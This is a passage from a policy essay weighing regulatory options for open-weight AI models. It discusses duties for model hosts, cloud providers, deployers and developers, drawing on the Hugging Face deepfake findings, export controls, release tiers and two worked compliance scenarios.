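Foreign competition still matters because American developers would bear costs that their Chinese rivals avoid. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. MacCarthy suggests requiring every model to comply with safety rules as a condition of access to the American market, which would also give Washington something to bargain with. This requirement could influence companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI, which want paying customers abroad.

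Foreign models may not remain available. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that both Washington and Beijing had signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. China's October draft instead offered open releases an easy licence, but its government could change course again.

### Who profits from each position?

Axios observed that a company's way of making money can help predict its view of open-weight AI.

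| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Signed the letter and launched an alliance for open models | Sells chips, so more models mean more demand |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Signed the letter and opposes costly state rules | Invests in start-ups |
| Anthropic | Wants mandatory tests for capable models, open or closed | Sells access to closed models |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter but also warned officials about powerful open models | Sells access to mostly closed models, though it has published some weights |

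Critics of closed developers, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Amodei's proposals to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, or training on a rival model's outputs, would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The industry letter defends ordinary distillation and wants narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

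The proposal for mandatory testing is harder to dismiss as self-interest, since it would also bind Anthropic. The company has supported a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months, with public reports. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements, according to Axios. But large companies can afford such tests more easily than small rivals, so even a rule that binds everyone may help the largest firms. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

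These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but we can't tell from them who is right. They also don't always predict a company's position, since OpenAI appears on both sides.

### Low-risk models and the most capable ones

The camps disagree much less about low-risk models. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models entirely from mandatory testing, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya also wants regulation to focus on capability and risk rather than on openness alone. The arguments about cost and displacement are strongest for low-risk models, and it matters less that nobody can withdraw them.

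Some disagreement remains even here. Atkinson's concerns about copyright and privacy apply to a small model as much as to a large one, because the people whose work or personal data was used to train it have the same rights. An image generator that produces fake sexual pictures of real people may also need specific rules, even if it would pass every test for whether it can help with hacking or biological weapons.

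For the most capable models, the two sides disagree about what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. The industry letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Ho, whose views Farahany summarises in her newsletter, thinks there isn't enough evidence for either openness or closure. He wants officials to collect reports of actual harm, as the US drug regulator does. Amodei wants developers to test these models for danger before releasing them.

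Waiting for reports of harm is reasonable with a hosted model, because its developer can still change it or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the reports would come too late for that model and could only inform decisions about the next one. But no test can prove a model is harmless, so a law that demanded proof could keep useful models unpublished indefinitely. A workable testing duty would have to specify which results are bad enough to stop a release.

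## Which rules lie between full exemption and equal treatment?

Lawmakers have options between exempting open models and treating them exactly like closed ones. They can assign some duties to those who still have control after release, such as model-hosting sites, cloud companies, and those who modify models or deploy them in products. They can also reduce a developer's duties if, for example, the model passes a safety test or the developer releases it only to researchers.

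### Model-hosting sites

A company that hosts models, such as Hugging Face, knows who uploaded a model, how the uploader describes it and how often people download it. It can refuse the upload, demand documentation, make downloaders apply for access or delete the file. It can't see what anyone does with a downloaded copy.

Hugging Face's own rules leave much of the work of preventing misuse to uploaders. ConductAtlas tracks websites' terms, and its *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a requirement that uploaders take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use their uploads to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it preferred users and model authors to resolve conflicts together, with Hugging Face "intervening only when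 necessary". Anyone can report a model, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* says this opens a public discussion. That is sensible for reporting a broken file, but a woman who finds a model built to generate nude pictures of her may not want to complain in public.

Hugging Face also runs models. Its Spaces feature lets people use a model in their browser, so requests and results pass through a service the company operates. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces with a picture of a clothed woman, and seven undressed her, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The researchers then set up their own Spaces, which they did not advertise for sexual use. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of the requests they received were sexual, and that 83% of those, so about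 61% of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person.

In a letter published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan noted that only 3% of nearly 500 Spaces in the study showed signs of checking their output, and none checked the requests. Hugging Face had reportedly said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform, and Hassan asked what it had tried. The company may be right about the whole platform, because each Space can run its uploader's own code. But it could at least test the most popular image editors, as AI Forensics did with a six-word prompt.

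Australia has gone further than most countries in regulating model hosts by law. A binding standard from the Australian Government (2024) applies to internet services based anywhere, to the extent that they serve people in Australia. It includes a category for "model distribution platforms", which are services that let users upload machine-learning models and whose purposes include making such models available. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which covers material such as pornography, sets specific measures for these platforms but doesn't require them to assess their risks. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner closed investigation into technology company* gives the maximum penalty for breaking such codes or standards as 49.5 million Australian dollars.

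The Australian rules have had some effect. The regulator, eSafety, describes hosts as "gatekeepers", much like app stores, and says that Hugging Face changed its terms for account holders after eSafety raised concerns about compliance. The definition of a model distribution platform is still open to dispute. In a letter in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub denied being one, partly because it blocks files above 100 mebibytes. At two bytes per parameter, that limit excludes any model with more than about 52 million parameters, which supports GitHub's argument, although GitHub also offers a separate feature for larger files.

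Strict rules at one site can move models to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, another model-sharing site, announced a ban on models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Users then organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. This is a reason to give all large hosts the same duties. Removal can still help when a model moves to an obscure site, because a casual user is less likely to find it there.

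Atkinson wants hosts to require a full model card and a description of the training data for every model. Hosts would also have to make uploaders correct improper licences, and remove a model if its uploader doesn't fix a problem when given the chance. A host could automate much of this, but an automatic check would find missing documents more easily than false ones. Most of the nearly three million repositories on Hugging Face have hardly any downloads, so hosts could sensibly reserve human checks for popular models and those that people report.

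### Cloud companies

A cloud company knows who its customers are, how they pay and how many chips they rent. If it offers an open model as a ready-made service, it can also filter requests and close accounts. A company that only rents out machines may know little about what runs on them.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best positioned to act. This is most plausible for very large models, which most people can run only on rented chips. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop, so its users don't need a cloud company.

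The United States currently requires little of cloud companies here. The Biden administration proposed requiring them to report certain foreign customers who trained powerful models, but the rules never took effect. Checking the identity of customers who rent large clusters would be a fairly modest duty. Requiring companies to inspect everything their customers run would be much worse, because it would remove the privacy that leads a hospital to choose an open model.

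Cloud services can also supervise modification. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune models with their own data and training methods while the weights stay on its servers. The company says this provides most of the benefits of openness while letting it monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access. It concedes that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access does. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who wants to avoid this supervision can fine-tune a copy elsewhere.

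### Where export controls can still act

Khawam, who thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, begins with the June 2026 order covering Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order made Anthropic disable both models for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the order relied on a 2018 law on controls over emerging technologies and a regulation that lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence. A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls it unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from a foreigner. The government lifted the order after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain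 while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

An order like this would accomplish little once a model's weights were public. The rescinded 2025 rule on model weights had a further gap, as Gomes points out, because it exempted any "published" model. A developer could have escaped the controls by releasing its own model. To stop a dangerous release, a control would have to cover publication itself. An article in Just Security warns that controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse.

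Controlling hardware is more promising. Another Just Security article says that controls on advanced chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays, though they can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Controls on chips and rented clusters could slow the training of the next large open model, or make it harder to run a trillion-parameter model at scale. They are poorly suited to small image generators, and they would not stop an American criminal from using an American cloud.

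### People who modify models and businesses that deploy them

Someone who modifies a model knows what they changed and can test the result before republishing it. But EU and Californian law impose no obligations on most modifiers, even those who remove a model's refusals, because under both, a modifier's obligations depend on how much computing power the change used.

A rule could instead depend on the purpose of the change. Anyone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards and republished it might have to disclose the removal and name the original model. Sites could make this a condition of uploading, and the simulation by Xu and colleagues suggests that mandatory declarations can work with only moderate enforcement, at least for licences. But uploaders can lie or use another site. Researchers have good reasons to study such models, so a label would be easier to justify than a ban.

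Deployers usually see the most of how a model is used. A company that runs a "nudify" website, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, receives every photograph and could refuse to process it. The website's purpose is also more obvious than that of a general image model. It therefore makes sense that the EU's new ban on such systems puts the duty on deployers. Australia has also enforced its rules against deployers. In September 2025, eSafety opened an investigation into a company whose nudify services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and the company later withdrew them from the country. eSafety took action against another major service in 2026, two months after new codes came into force.

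Regulators can act against a website that sells fake nudes because it needs customers and a way to take payments. Duties on deployers would do nothing about the criminals who wrote the bank's fifty scam messages, because they deployed the model only for their own use.

### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act offers a possible model for non-profit developers. Slater cites its lighter regime for "open-source software stewards". Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. Article 24 requires them to have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with regulators. They must also report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that they help develop the software. Article 64 exempts stewards from administrative fines.

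A similar regime for AI might require a university to document its model, provide a contact address and report serious incidents it learned about. The university could do all of this without controlling other people's copies, and it would not risk a ruinous fine for missing a form. The comparison with software is weaker when something goes wrong, because a security update usually fixes a software flaw, whereas criminals can keep using the old version of a model. The regime would also be too light for a non-profit that released a model near the frontier, so it would need to cover only models below a set level of capability.

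### Release tiers based on demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would remain open. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could experiment with the model without getting its weights.

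AI safety institutes would take the lead on thresholds and test methods. Özcan and colleagues give the "safety case" as an example of how to judge a release. It consists of precise claims about a system's safety, the evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. A developer might claim that its model gives a novice no serious help with biological weapons, even after hostile fine-tuning, and support this with test results.

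The main weakness is that governments haven't agreed on the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues note that the institutes have different priorities, and that Singapore's focuses more on particular applications of AI than on frontier models. The middle tier is also vulnerable to leaks, since any approved researcher could release the weights. A sandbox avoids this risk, but somebody has to pay to run it. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

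### A safe harbour for research

A safe harbour is a legal protection for those who meet stated conditions. Atkinson, who otherwise opposes special treatment for open models, would offer one to organisations that meet all four of these:

1. The organisation is a non-profit.
2. Its main purpose is scientific research, not product development.
3. It releases its models and data only for non-commercial use, on terms that require changed versions to carry the same conditions.
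4. It gives access only to verified researchers.

Other developers could ask a democratic body for an exemption. A developer that trained only on licensed or public-domain material would not need one and could release its model on any terms, because Atkinson designed the safe harbour mainly for copyright, privacy and contract problems with training data. The safe harbour doesn't include a test for dangerous capabilities.

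Atkinson acknowledges that enforcement would be difficult, but the fourth condition is a bigger problem for open-weight developers. It rules out open weights altogether, because the public could no longer download the model. Even Ai2, the non-profit where he used to work, would not qualify if it kept releasing its models to everyone under permissive licences. The third condition also conflicts with EU law, under which a model loses the open-source exemption if its licence forbids commercial use. A developer that restricted its model to qualify for Atkinson's protection could therefore face more paperwork in Europe.

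### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and large AI companies have asked Congress to protect them from it when they work together on security threats. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that use this protection to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

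The think tank mainly wants to compete with China. It argues that many developers now start with Qwen or DeepSeek because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. Regular releases would also let many cloud companies offer the same model, which would push prices down towards the cost of computing. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, shares the worry about China and wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

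The trade works only if companies need the protection. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to ensure that antitrust law doesn't deter legitimate work on AI security. But *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) says companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. If Miller is right, a company could decline the trade and keep its weights private. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

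A release schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators. A company whose models kept failing would miss its deadlines and might lose its antitrust protection, so it would have a strong interest in a lenient test. Congress could reduce this pressure by letting the company release an older or weaker model instead. The trade would impose no duties on Moonshot, a university or anyone else who didn't ask for the protection.

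### A university's 7-billion-parameter model

Suppose a university trains a text model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens and wants to publish it under the Apache 2.0 licence. The usual formula gives 1.7 × 10^23 training operations. At the rental prices used earlier, that would cost about $470,000.

The model is slightly above the European Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. If the release counts as a commercial activity, the university must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data. If it counts as pure research, the university may have no obligations. California's SB 53 doesn't apply, because the model used about a six-hundredth of the computing needed for the law to apply.

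Under a tiered scheme, the university would remove the model's refusals and run inexpensive shared tests for dangerous abilities. If the altered model failed beginner-level tasks, the university would document the result and publish the weights.

Atkinson's proposal would be the most demanding. If the training data included copyrighted books or personal information, the university would qualify for his safe harbour only if it limited the model to verified researchers. That might protect authors, but a small hospital could no longer download the model to summarise patient records. Duties on cloud companies would make almost no difference, because the model runs on a laptop.

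### A large company's model near the frontier

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in annual revenue wants to publish a model with a trillion parameters. It uses 60 billion parameters per token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which gives 1.4 × 10^25 training operations. The company has never trained a larger model. In hostile testing, a version that does not refuse requests completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts.

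EU law presumes that this model has systemic risk, so the company must assess and reduce that risk before release. SB 53 requires nothing, because training the model used only 14% of the law's compute threshold. Under a purely voluntary code, the company could publish the weights the next day, unless it had promised not to and chose to keep that promise.

A tiered scheme would probably start with monitored access for defenders. The company could then offer hosted fine-tuning to approved customers, and publish the weights only if new evidence showed that defences had improved enough. If the company had claimed antitrust protection under the Manhattan Institute's trade, the attack result would go to independent evaluators, who could delay the release. Model hosts and cloud providers would matter more here than in the university's case, because few people could run the model without renting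 hardware. But they would be a second line of defence, because a well-funded attacker could buy its own hardware.

| Rules | University's model | Company's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU law | Copyright policy and data summary, if the release is commercial | Those two, plus documentation, risk assessment, hostile testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing, unless training exceeds 10^26 operations |
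| Purely voluntary code | Whatever the university promises | Whatever the company promises |
| Tiered scheme | A cheap test without refusals, and documentation | Hostile testing, outside review and staged access, with the weights last or not at all |

### Where the designs agree

None of these designs calls for developers to monitor private copies. The Commission's rules, the release tiers and the Manhattan Institute's trade would all let the university publish its model with little or no safety work. All three would also have someone examine a model like the company's before its weights become public. SB 53 would not cover that model, and Atkinson's safe harbour does not address dangerous capabilities.

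There is also broad agreement that hosts and other intermediaries should act on problems they know about. The dispute is over how hard they should look. Slater would base duties on actual knowledge, as California did in its law on marking AI-generated content. Atkinson would also hold a host responsible for what it "reasonably should know". Hugging Face could wait for a complaint about a nudify Space under Slater's standard, but would probably have to test the most popular image editors itself under Atkinson's.
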